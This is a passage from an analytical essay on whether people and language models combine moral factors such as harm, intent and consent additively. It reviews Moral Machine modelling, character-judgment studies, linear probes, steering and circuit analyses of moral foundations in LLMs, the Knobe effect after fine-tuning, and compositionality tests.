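The additive model's predictions differed most from the network's when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one dilemma, the additive model predicted that 70% of participants would let the car hit the person. The network predicted 27%, and 30% actually did. In the additive model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that people come before animals, fitted the model again, and repeated the process. After four rounds, their model included combinations of two and three features and matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%, and every weight could still be inspected. Even predicting the majority choice in every dilemma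 would give an accuracy of only 80.4%.

The gain in overall accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points, but that average obscures errors of 40 points in particular kinds of case. Overall accuracy is also weak evidence about unfamiliar combinations, because the researchers did not build the test set from combinations missing from the training data.

They followed up three of the effects in new experiments. In the clearest one, participants chose between a girl and an old woman, or between the same two with an adult woman added to each side. In the additive model the extra woman makes no difference:

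(girl + woman) − (old woman + woman) = girl − old woman

This holds whatever curve turns the difference in value into a probability, so rescaling the probabilities can't explain a change. People's choices did change when the girl's side was crossing illegally, as they were less willing to save it if an adult was present. Of the four comparisons where the researchers predicted such a difference, three showed a significant one, as did one of the eight where they predicted none. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the rules but not a group with an adult in it. Choices could also change if each extra person added less value to a group, but then they should change when the children cross legally too.

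The evidence that the other two effects are interactions is weaker. When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants saved criminals between 11 and 28% less often than other humans. A low fixed value for criminals would produce that result without an interaction. The evidence for an interaction is that the larger model fitted better when the general preference for people over animals was not applied to criminals. The third effect appeared when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, participants saved that person at a rate halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossers. If it was heading for a man or a large person, the rate was close to that for illegal crossers. However, the experiment measured "halfway" in percentages, and equal steps in log-odds can be unequal steps in percentages, as in the earlier example of the two scales.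 An additive model could therefore produce at least some of the asymmetry.

### Judging a person by several acts

People also combine moral information when they judge a person instead of an act. In *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character*, Landy and Perry (2024) found in a study of 720 participants that honesty, helpfulness, compassion, loyalty and responsibility mattered most. Participants seemed to average whatever they knew about someone. In their summary for the Cognitive Science Society, *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, Landy and Perry describe the result as "simple, unweighted averages". They also looked for a point at which a virtue becomes excessive and found none.

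Averaging a fixed number of traits is additive, since each trait contributes its score divided by that number. Averaging differs from adding when the number of traits changes. Suppose we learn a fact about someone that scores 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the only fact we knew before scored 9, the average falls to 7.5, but if it scored 2, the average rises to 4. No additive rule can make the same fact lower one person's rating and raise another's, on any order-preserving scale. A test that always describes people by two traits would miss this difference.

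People seem to be less forgiving when they combine deeds than when they combine traits. In 1972, Birnbaum asked people to rate someone's morality from a set of deeds and found that the worst deed carried extra weight. In 1974, Riskey and Birnbaum reported that good deeds improve how people judge someone who has done something bad, but don't fully make up for the bad deed.

Extra weight on a terrible deed creates an interaction. For example, a terrible deed might have a score of 1 and a weight of 3, while ordinary good deeds have a weight of 1. Replacing a good deed worth 6 with one worth 8 then raises the average by 1 if the person's other deed is also worth 8 (from 7 to 8), but by only 0.5 if the other deed is the terrible one (from (3 + 6)/4 = 2.25 to (3 + 8)/4 = 2.75). Both changes are increases, so a rescaling could make them equal. For likeableness, Birnbaum's separate task of judging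 differences suggested that such interactions are real, which makes real interactions more plausible for morality too.

Giving the worst deed a fixed weight of 3 doesn't explain why good deeds never fully compensate for it. With one bad deed worth 1 and 97 good deeds worth 8 each, the average would be (3 + 776)/100 = 7.79, close to a clean record. If judgments level off well below that, the worst deed must keep a constant share of the total weight, however many good deeds there are. People also give more credit for a good act that comes after a harm, and more again if it makes up for a harm of a similar kind, so an unordered list of deeds leaves out information they use.

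None of this directly contradicts Landy and Perry, because "rarely honest" describes a tendency while a poisoning is a single event. A model that averages traits and gives extra weight to the worst deed could match people's judgments in both tasks.

### Are the human patterns correct?

Using these ratings as an answer key assumes that people combine factors correctly. This assumption has some support. Philosophers also rely on judgments about cases, as Kagan does in his argument against the additive model. Some of the patterns also match principles that people defend on reflection. Leniency towards children who cross illegally resembles the legal requirement that an offender knew the act was wrong. Cushman opens with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their behaviour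 was equally wrong, yet Cushman thinks it wouldn't seem right to fine the second driver only $250.

Personal force is much harder to defend. Greene and colleagues call it "normatively ugly" and ask whether philosophers who trust the intuition that intended harm is worse will also accept that personal force matters. If intention matters to people mainly when personal force is involved, the intuition gives weaker support to a principle about intention alone. Personal force may be a proxy for a factor that is easier to justify, and Greene and colleagues allow that later work may reinterpret it. The Moral Machine results are just as hard to interpret, because the same method found that people excuse children and that they are reluctant to give men and large people the benefit of the doubt. The statistics alone can't distinguish a moral principle from a prejudice.

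Researchers can look for errors in moral judgment by showing the same people both versions of a case. Gaboriaud and colleagues describe work by Kneer and Machery in which different people read the lucky and unlucky versions, and the outcome affected their judgments of wrongness, blame and permissibility. When the same people judged both versions, the outcome affected only their judgments of punishment. Most of the original effect came from a belief that the unlucky agent had been more negligent. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes this as inferring a person's mental state backwards from the outcome. The Knobe effect, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful, may be another example.

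Backwards inference could also explain why the outcome matters less when harm is intended, since a reader who already knows that the agent was malicious has little left to infer. The interaction would then come from how readers recognise the factors, not from how they combine them. The inference is sensible in ordinary life, where accidents are some evidence of carelessness, but it's a mistake when the story states what the agent believed. Gan and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. Their students read all four versions of every story, though never close together, and still rated accidental harm more than two points below no harm.

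People also differ from one another. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 boys in institutional care with 22 who lived with their families. The boys in care judged accidental harm to be worse than attempted harm, and the others judged the reverse. No common rescaling can make the two groups agree, because they rank the two kinds of harm differently. Baez and colleagues link the difference to difficulty working out what other people think, and treat it as a developmental problem. They may well be right, but their interpretation means correcting one group's verdicts by a standard other than what its members say. Anyone who uses human ratings to mark a model's answers has to decide whether the majority's verdicts also need correcting.

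## Whether models represent moral factors separately

To combine harm, intent and consent correctly in an unfamiliar case, a model must represent them separately, whichever rule for combining them is right. Most research so far has studied moral foundations rather than moral factors, and it shows much more about what models detect than about how they reach verdicts.

### Six foundation directions

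Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate linear probe for each of the six foundations on Ai2's OLMo-2 models with about one billion and seven billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence had moral content and the other was neutral but similar in length, grammar and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight. In the smaller model, every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, although a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%.

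The angles between the six probe directions are more informative than the probes' accuracy. An average cosine near 1 would mean that the model has a single detector for moral content, while a cosine of 0 would mean that the foundations have nothing in common. At a typical layer of the smaller model, the average cosine was 0.26, and individual pairs ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority). The averages in the larger model were slightly lower, between 0.19 and 0.24 depending on the layer. The directions are therefore distinct but share a component.

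To check whether that component has to do with morality, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. This low figure depends on the use of neutral twins. When six non-moral contrasts instead shared the same 40 neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, because each direction then pointed away from the same sentences.

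Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the six foundation directions have emotion in common rather than morality. The sentiment probe can't settle this because it is the only emotional contrast among the six non-moral ones, so it can't show whether directions for different emotions resemble each other. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control that would help, pairing sentences that express several kinds of non-moral feeling with neutral counterparts, but did not run it.

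Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the larger model's hidden states for the moral sentences without using foundation labels, then compared the clusters with the foundations. The best match scored 0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, so the hidden states are not grouped mainly by foundation. This is consistent with the probe results, because a probe can pick out a small, consistent difference between sentences even when they differ far more in other ways.

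### What the foundation probes leave open

Each of these probes was trained to distinguish one foundation from neutral text, not from the other foundations. A care probe could do well on its own test and still give high scores to sentences about disloyalty. The relevant measure is interference, or how far a sentence about loyalty moves the care score. The cosine between the care and loyalty probes doesn't show how often the care probe gives such high scores.

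The directions also depend on the sentences used to estimate them. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a second set of directions from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated, five per foundation. The cosine between the two directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41, so they were more similar than directions for the same foundation from different datasets. Part of the gap is an artefact, because five vignettes give a noisy estimate and this method compared every foundation with the same neutral sentences. Still, the result gives little support for the idea that a "care direction" is the same across different kinds of text.

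Reblitz-Richardson also applied the probes to short narratives. The care and fairness probes still classified well, but the authority and loyalty probes were close to chance. The directions still scored the moral text higher than its neutral twin in over 95% of pairs. However, all the scores had shifted, so the cut-off learned from single statements was in the wrong place. The same could happen in a held-out combination, where a consent probe might rank the cases correctly but classify them all as "no consent".

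### Foundations in ordinary writing

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five of the foundations (all except liberty) in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They started with one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, and used a language model to expand each category to about 200 scenes. They estimated each foundation's direction by contrasting its scenes with ones in which someone merely breaks a social convention.

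Comparing moral scenes with convention scenes is a more demanding test than comparing them with neutral text, since both sets describe behaviour that people might disapprove of. It also partly provides the missing control for emotion, because the moral scenes did not generally score as more negative than the convention scenes on an automatic measure of sentiment. The loyalty scenes scored as more positive, and the authority scenes as more negative.

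Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation. In all seven models trained only to predict text, each foundation's posts tended to score higher on its direction than comparison posts did, but the differences were small. In the median model, a random authority post scored higher than a random comparison post about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. For loyalty the figure was 56%. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same posts to choose the best layer for each model and foundation. They also kept only posts with a single, confident label, which allows a clean test of each foundation but excludes every post in which two foundations occur together.

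Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models. The scores of their posts differed by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations, so the two sets overlapped almost completely. In one Llama model, the difference was 0.07 between loyalty and authority but 0.82 between sanctity and authority. Yu and colleagues take their results as support for the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions. The results support this view for care and sanctity, which were distinct in most models, but much less for the other three foundations.

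The two studies also differ on which foundations group together. In the smaller OLMo-2 model, care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found each relatively isolated. Neither study found the theory's division into foundations that protect individuals and foundations that bind groups, though the test in the OLMo models was too weak to detect it. Six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten.

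### Features and steering

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For each foundation, they took the ten features closest to its direction at a given layer. They ran 50,000 web documents through the model, collected the passages where each feature was most active, and had GPT-5.1 describe what each feature's passages had in common. Human experts checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

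Some features are more specific than a moral foundation. One Llama model has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, the kind of distinction a list of moral factors needs. Other features have a doubtful link to morality. One assigned to authority is for polite, expert-sounding answers to questions, and one assigned to fairness responds to discussions of the strength of evidence from medical studies. No feature got a confident label for loyalty.

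To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers steered each model with them while it answered a moral questionnaire. The added vector was at most a fifth as long as a typical hidden state, and at these strengths accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score for the foundation rose or fell almost exactly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering with the ten features usually worked better than steering with the foundation direction.

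The directions influence answers about their own foundation, but the main test doesn't show whether they influence only those answers, because it scored each direction only on the matching part of the questionnaire. A vector for authority could raise loyalty scores just as much, which is quite likely given the overlap between the two. The researchers also picked the layer where steering had the largest effect in the expected direction, which makes a positive result more likely. For an engineer who wants to change how much weight a model gives to consent without changing how it treats harm, the effects on the other scores matter as much as the effect on the target.

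### One circuit for moral and other verdicts

A model could represent several kinds of moral content and still use the same mechanism to evaluate them all. Liga and colleagues tested this with 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose confirmed what each pair was about. Eighty pairs were moral, 107 involved another standard (prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence), and 40 only described better and worse versions of something, such as a harvest.

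To measure what an attention head contributes, the researchers ran a model on the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with its output for the better phrase. They recorded how far the answer moved towards words like "right" and "good", and repeated this for every head. In each of the 14 models, they used one set of pairs to pick the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral prompts, then tested those heads on new pairs. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the other standards (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

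The models' preference for the better phrase depends partly on these heads. When Liga and colleagues removed the ten heads' contribution, the preference shrank by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the other standards. They repeated the test on 400 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, because they had written the short phrases themselves but not these scenarios. Removing the heads reduced the difference between the two classes by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

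The circuit also handles good or bad things that simply happen to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads carried the same share of the effect for pairs of these events as for rude or reckless acts. However, when models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a sentence with an evaluative word, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models. The circuit may therefore have more to do with producing words like "wrong" than with every kind of moral choice.

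### How a harm probe could detect badness instead

Liga and colleagues also computed two directions for the difference between acceptable and unacceptable phrases, one from the moral pairs and one from the pairs about non-moral standards. The two directions had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the direction from the non-moral pairs raised the evaluation of moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. A model's hidden states therefore contain something close to a general direction for good and bad. This direction may well be part of what the six foundation directions have in common, and researchers looking for a single moral factor could mistake it for that factor.

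Suppose a researcher trains a harm probe on stories in which the harmful version is always the worse one, and the probe learns the score h + 2b − 1.5. Here h is 1 if there is harm, b is 1 if the act is bad, and a positive score means "harm".

| | h | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harmless act (in training) | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Bruise in an agreed sparring bout (new) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

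The probe classifies every training case correctly but misses the bruise in the new case because it was mostly detecting badness. The model may still represent the bruise clearly. A probe for consent can fail in the same way if every act without consent in its training data is also wrong. The remedy is for the training data to include wrong acts that harm no one and harms that are no one's fault, both of which appear in the seven familiar cells of the sparring grid.

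### Features that respond to the word "morally"

A similar confound affects dictionary features. In 14 dictionaries for seven of their models, Liga and colleagues had found features that were much more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. However, the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and the neutral ones didn't. When the researchers added this ending to descriptive phrases, as in "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", the features reached 70 to 99% of their activity on moral phrases. When they removed "morally" from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1 and 33% of its original level. The features also responded to "ethically" at about four fifths of the original strength, to "socially" at about half and to "logically" at about a third.

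The scenes that Yu and colleagues used end after describing an event, so their features can't depend on a final "morally". But the experiment shows how easily a feature can be labeled moral because of a word that happens to accompany the moral examples. The experiment's dictionaries also captured very little of what changes in the hidden state between the better and worse versions of a phrase, so a model could represent a moral factor that its dictionary doesn't contain.

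### Information that barely affects the verdict

The models' hidden states encode which standard a phrase involves. The most careful evidence comes from 23 "twins", each consisting of two pairs of phrases that differ only in who bears the consequences. In one twin, one pair is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, a moral matter, and the other is about your own seatbelt, a matter of prudence. Liga and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states for their main phrases and applied it to the twins without further training. It picked out the moral pair 90% of the time. Since the scene and nearly all the words are the same in both pairs, the classifier can't have relied on topic alone.

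Interfering with the direction that carries this information weakened the moral verdict by only 2 to 11% in most of the models tested. The preference on non-moral pairs fell by about half as much or not at all, so the effect is specific to morality, but it is much smaller than the effect of the shared circuit. The experiment may underestimate the effect, because the researchers changed one direction in the hidden state of one layer, and a model could hold the same information elsewhere. For example, a classifier could identify the standard in 83% of cases from the output of the ten important heads, and equally often from that of ten random heads.

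A small effect is not necessarily a fault, because a model can correctly judge that mocking a child and ruining a hedge are both bad without using information about what kind of wrong each one is. That information matters more when two considerations conflict or when one should cancel the other. To judge the sparring case, for example, a model needs to use the fact that Ana agreed, not just a general association between deliberate bruising and badness.

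### The Knobe effect

Intent and harm are especially hard to separate because the judgment of one may depend on the other. In the Knobe effect, named after philosopher Joshua Knobe, people judge a bad side effect to be more intentional than a good one, even when the agent's state of mind is the same. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. In the stories with good side effects, the agent knows the act will help someone and is equally indifferent. Readers rate from 0 to 10 how intentionally the agent brought about the side effect.

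Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave 80 such stories to three language models. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and a fine-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. For comparison, they cite an earlier experiment in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories.

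| | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

The gap was small in every base model and much larger after fine-tuning. In a larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, it rose from 0.39 to 6.07, about twice the human gap. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias. But the base models' ratings don't prove that they represent intent and outcome separately, because a model that has never learned to answer rating questions may give every story a middling rating regardless of what it represents internally.

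The researchers also tried to remove the effect. They ran the base and fine-tuned versions on the same story, replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the base model's, and then ran the later layers. At the best layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. They describe this as a precise repair that lowers scores on standard benchmarks by about one percentage point.

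Some individual scores changed by more than that average. The patched Mistral model lost almost ten points on a test of truthfulness and gained about six on a test of general knowledge, which brought it closer to the base model on both. Replacing a whole hidden state discards everything that fine-tuning had changed up to that layer, so the method doesn't isolate a representation of intent. A model that gave the same number to every story would also produce a gap of exactly zero. The experiment shows that the effect depends on what the fine-tuned model computes in its earlier layers, but not that those layers contain a separable bias.

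### Why the effect matters for combining factors

An experimenter who crosses harm with intent assumes that changing the harm doesn't change the intent. The Knobe effect violates this assumption because a bad side effect makes the act seem more intentional to the model. Suppose a model calculates blame by adding 2 points for harm and half a point for each point of perceived intentionality. If it perceives intent as the fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B does, a bad side effect adds 2 points directly and another 0.5 × (9.92 − 6.09) ≈ 1.9 points through perceived intentionality, for a total of 3.9. If the story instead states that the agent was trying to bring the outcome about, perceived intentionality is already 10, so harm adds only 2 points. The experimenter sees an interaction of −1.9 even though the model simply adds the two factors. The same kind of mistake may explain why a bad outcome seems to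 matter less to people when the agent meant harm.

It is unclear how far this applies to Ana and Ben. In the Knobe stories, the agent foresees a side effect and doesn't care about it, and "intentionally" is most open to interpretation in such cases. Ben either slipped or wanted it to hurt, and a model may easily represent his intent separately from the bruise when the cases are this clear. A model could also represent Bill's state of mind correctly but have learned from people to use "intentionally" when somebody deserves criticism. Raimondi and colleagues did compare hidden states for stories with bad and good side effects, and found larger differences in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models. But those stories have different outcomes, so their hidden states should differ even in a model that represents intent perfectly.

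### Intent and consent

Fairly strong evidence now shows that linear methods can detect several moral foundations in models from four families, and that the directions for these foundations are not all the same. The evidence is weaker for loyalty and authority, and researchers don't yet know how much steering one foundation changes the others.

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no comparable evidence for intent or consent, and no probe trained specifically on either factor. The closest work includes *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), which trains linear probes at every layer to predict how a model's reasoning divides among five ethical frameworks. These frameworks are general approaches to ethics, not facts about what someone meant or agreed to. Some of the moral phrases that Liga and colleagues wrote are about consent, but their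 main results don't separate these from the others.

Success with foundations gives only limited reason to expect success with these factors. A sentence's vocabulary often reveals its foundation, since betrayal and disobedience have their own words. In the smaller OLMo-2 model, the foundation probes were already 94 to 100% accurate at the first layer, where the model has done little more than encode the individual words. Consent can depend on word order alone, since word order can determine whether Ana or Ben agreed. The seatbelt twins are an encouraging sign that hidden states can capture who is affected, but they don't involve consent.

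A probe for intent also needs labels that don't depend on harm. If a researcher labels stories by asking people whether the agent acted intentionally, the Knobe effect enters the training data, and the probe will learn to give higher scores to stories with harmful outcomes. The researcher can avoid this by basing the labels on the agent's aim as written in the story. They could then train the probe on stories without harm and check whether its scores rise when the only change is that somebody gets hurt.

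## Whether a combined case is represented as the sum of its parts

A model may have one direction for care and another for authority. A case in which a nurse breaks a rule to spare a patient pain involves both. If hidden states are additive, the hidden state for this case contains the same care and authority vectors that appear in simpler cases, and an engineer could adjust one without changing the other.

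### Fifteen kinds of dilemma

Reblitz-Richardson ran an experiment that set one moral foundation against another. Six foundations form 15 pairs, and a language model wrote 20 short scenarios for each pair, 300 in all. In one scenario, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Every scenario had a neutral counterpart of similar length.

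For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to tell 16 of the scenarios from their twins. On the remaining four, the probes averaged 94% accuracy at their best layers. The experiment then compared the direction of each dilemma probe with the directions of the earlier probes, which had learned from sentences about a single foundation. The care and authority directions define a plane, and every direction in that plane is a weighted sum of the two. A score S measures the share of the dilemma direction that lies in the plane:

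S = (d·a)² + (d·b)²

Here d is the dilemma direction, a is the care direction, and b is the authority direction with the part along a removed and the rest rescaled to length 1. A score of 1 means the dilemma direction is a weighted sum of the care and authority directions, and a score of 0 means it is at right angles to both.

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, with care as (1, 0, 0) and authority as (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the part of authority that points along care leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives b = (0, 1, 0). If the dilemma direction is (3/13, 4/13, 12/13), then S = 9/169 + 16/169 ≈ 0.15. The other 0.85 comes from the third number, which is zero for both foundations.

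The table gives the average scores and, for comparison, the share of each dilemma direction that lies in the planes of foundations the dilemma doesn't involve. OLMoE is a related model that sends each token through only some of its components.

| | Dilemma's own foundations | Unrelated foundations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, best layer for each pair | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2 1B, average over layers | 0.091 | 0.039 |
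| OLMo-2 7B, best layer for each pair | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| OLMoE, best layer for each pair | 0.118 | 0.045 |

Unrelated foundations are a fairer comparison than a random direction, which would score about 0.001, because all the moral directions have something in common. Picking the best layer inflates the scores, but the gap remains when Reblitz-Richardson averages over all layers. The scores are squared cosines, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. A share of 0.118 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.34 between the dilemma direction and the nearest direction in the plane.

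The two foundations in a pair usually contributed about equally. In 14 of the 15 pairs, one foundation accounted for 40 to 58% of the overlap, and in the remaining pair sanctity outweighed fairness. Dilemmas that share a foundation, such as care against authority and care against loyalty, had more similar directions (an average cosine of 0.273) than those that don't (0.196). When Reblitz-Richardson shuffled the labels 10,000 times, a difference this large almost never appeared.

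This is good evidence that something from the single-foundation sentences recurs in the dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that the model represents the moral tension rather than a judgment it has already settled. Equal contributions can't establish that, because every scenario mentions both concerns and the probes learned only to separate dilemmas from neutral text. A balanced direction is therefore likely whether or not the model has also reached a verdict, which could be represented outside the plane.

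### The other 88 percent

About 88% of the average dilemma direction lies outside the plane spanned by its two foundations. Adding the other four foundations raises the share they account for, averaged over all layers, only from 0.091 to 0.109. Reblitz-Richardson describes the remainder as "conflict-specific", perhaps a representation of trade-offs and tension. That interpretation would support the view that a combination of factors is more than their sum, but there are other explanations.

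Narrative style is one possible reason the dilemma directions differ from the foundation directions. The foundation probes were trained on plain statements, while the dilemmas are short stories. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped all 21 directions by similarity, the six foundations fell into one cluster and the 15 dilemmas into another. The separation disappeared when only the part of each direction within the span of the foundations was compared. This shows that the difference lies outside that span, but not what it is. Reblitz-Richardson attributes it to style, but a representation of conflict shared by the dilemmas would produce the same result.

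The cosines show that dilemmas share some of the remainder. If about 0.11 of each dilemma direction lies within the space of the six foundations, that space can contribute at most about 0.11 to the average cosine between two dilemmas. Dilemmas with no foundation in common have an average cosine of 0.196, so at least about 0.08 must come from something else they share. That could equally be conflict or storytelling. Stories that raise only one moral concern would help separate these explanations, because they have the style without the conflict.

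Measurement error is another explanation. A direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions is hard to estimate from 16 pairs of texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied directions for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable estimate of most of them. Such errors make S much smaller. Suppose a dilemma direction really is an equal sum of two foundation directions at right angles, but each of the three estimates has a cosine of only 0.6 with its true direction. If the errors are independent, the measured share will be 0.6² × 0.6² ≈ 0.13, close to the observed value, even though the true share is 1.

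Reblitz-Richardson checked for noise by drawing 16 pairs at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, and training the probe again. The new direction had an average cosine above 0.7 with the original in 239 of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer. A cosine of 0.7 is a weak standard. If a direction were the average of 16 random vectors at right angles to one another, resampling would give a cosine of about 1/√(2 − 1/16) ≈ 0.72, because the new sample reuses many of the same vectors. A probe's weights aren't exactly an average, and accurate classification of new scenarios rules out pure noise, but a direction could contain a lot of noise and still pass this check.

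Even directions estimated for the same foundation overlap only partly. Two methods of estimating a foundation's direction from the same sentences agreed with a cosine of 0.67 to 0.72, an overlap of about half. In the 7B model, the noisy directions from the psychologists' vignettes overlapped with the originals by at most about 4%, so a 9% overlap between a dilemma direction and the plane of its two foundations doesn't look small.

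Noise affects both a dilemma's own foundations and unrelated ones, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the size of the remainder almost impossible to interpret. An engineer who edits the care direction can't tell from this experiment whether the edit will miss most of what the model represents about care in a dilemma, or will only seem to miss it because the directions are imprecise.

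### Conflict without gating

In the nurse's dilemma, care favours giving the painkiller and authority opposes it, and both affect the verdict. In the sparring match, consent instead removes the bruise's effect on the verdict. A model could represent every conflict as an exact sum of its parts and still be unable to represent one factor removing another's effect.

The score S also squares each foundation's contribution, which removes its sign, so a dilemma direction that contained the reverse of the care direction would get the same score. A full test of additivity would need four versions of the nurse's story, with and without the patient's pain and with and without the rule against the painkiller. The experiment pairs each scenario only with a neutral version and doesn't record the model's verdicts. If an edit to care passes a test on these dilemmas, that is no evidence that consent will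 still cancel harm after the edit.

### Predicting a combination from the others

Outside ethics, researchers have tested additivity by predicting the vectors of combinations they left out. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used 2,458 sentences from conversations with a digital assistant, each converted into an embedding, a single vector for the whole sentence. Each sentence was labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a question about adventure films at a particular cinema in Newark had the labels location, theatre name and genre.

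The sentences contained 90 different combinations of concepts. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each combination, set one combination aside, and used the other 89 to estimate a vector for every concept. They added the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination and compared the sum with that combination's actual embedding. They then repeated the test with shuffled labels. The last two columns show how often the correct embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction.

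| | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | In top five, real | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

These figures are meaningful only when compared with the results for shuffled labels. Llama's cosine of 0.94 is close to the maximum of 1, but shuffled labels give 0.82 because all its embeddings point in similar directions. In an untrained version of BERT, an early language model, real and shuffled labels both gave 0.99.

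Some of the additivity may also have little to do with meaning. With the untrained BERT model, the correct embedding was among the nearest five 44% of the time, compared with 48% after two million training steps, presumably because sentences about the same concepts share words. Averaging vectors over tokens also favours an additive result. Guo and colleagues did this for the SBERT and Llama embeddings, and Reblitz-Richardson did it too.

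Addition works less well for the parts of single words. Guo and colleagues tried to predict the vectors of 278 words from their roots and suffixes, such as "weightily" from "weight", "y" and "ly". They used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.44, higher than with shuffled labels but far from a match. They also list expressions for which addition should fail, including "hot dog" and the sarcastic "Great job, you broke it again".

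The concepts in a cinema request rarely change one another's meaning. For example, a film's genre doesn't change what "location" means. These results suggest that an engineer could remove "location" from an embedding with a roughly predictable effect. They give little reason to expect the same for "harm", because how much a harm matters depends on whether the victim agreed to it.

### Red cars, small elephants and alleged thieves

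Adjectives are a closer parallel to moral factors, because some change what the rest of a phrase contributes. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. An alleged thief may not be a thief, so "alleged" cancels part of the noun's meaning, much as consent can cancel the wrongness of harm.

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested such phrases in four families of fairly small models. For each family they compared a base model, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a larger model. They asked the models whether one phrase or sentence follows from another, and also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the hidden states. The probes performed consistently above chance in every family, usually best in the middle layers, but the models' own answers were erratic. On a test of whether a sentence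 remains true when the adjective is removed, the 7B LLaMA-2 model scored 78 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 18 after. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the base model scored 78 and the larger model 13.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that models encode how adjectives and nouns combine but don't reliably use this in their answers. Some of this gap between encoding and answers may come from models that gave the same answer every time. On the test with red cars and small elephants, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score for always giving the same answer when two answers are equally common. On the adjective-removal test, three models from different families all scored exactly 78.49, so some of the best results probably also come from models that never changed their answer. Such models may not be responding to the question, so they haven't necessarily failed to combine adjectives and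 nouns.

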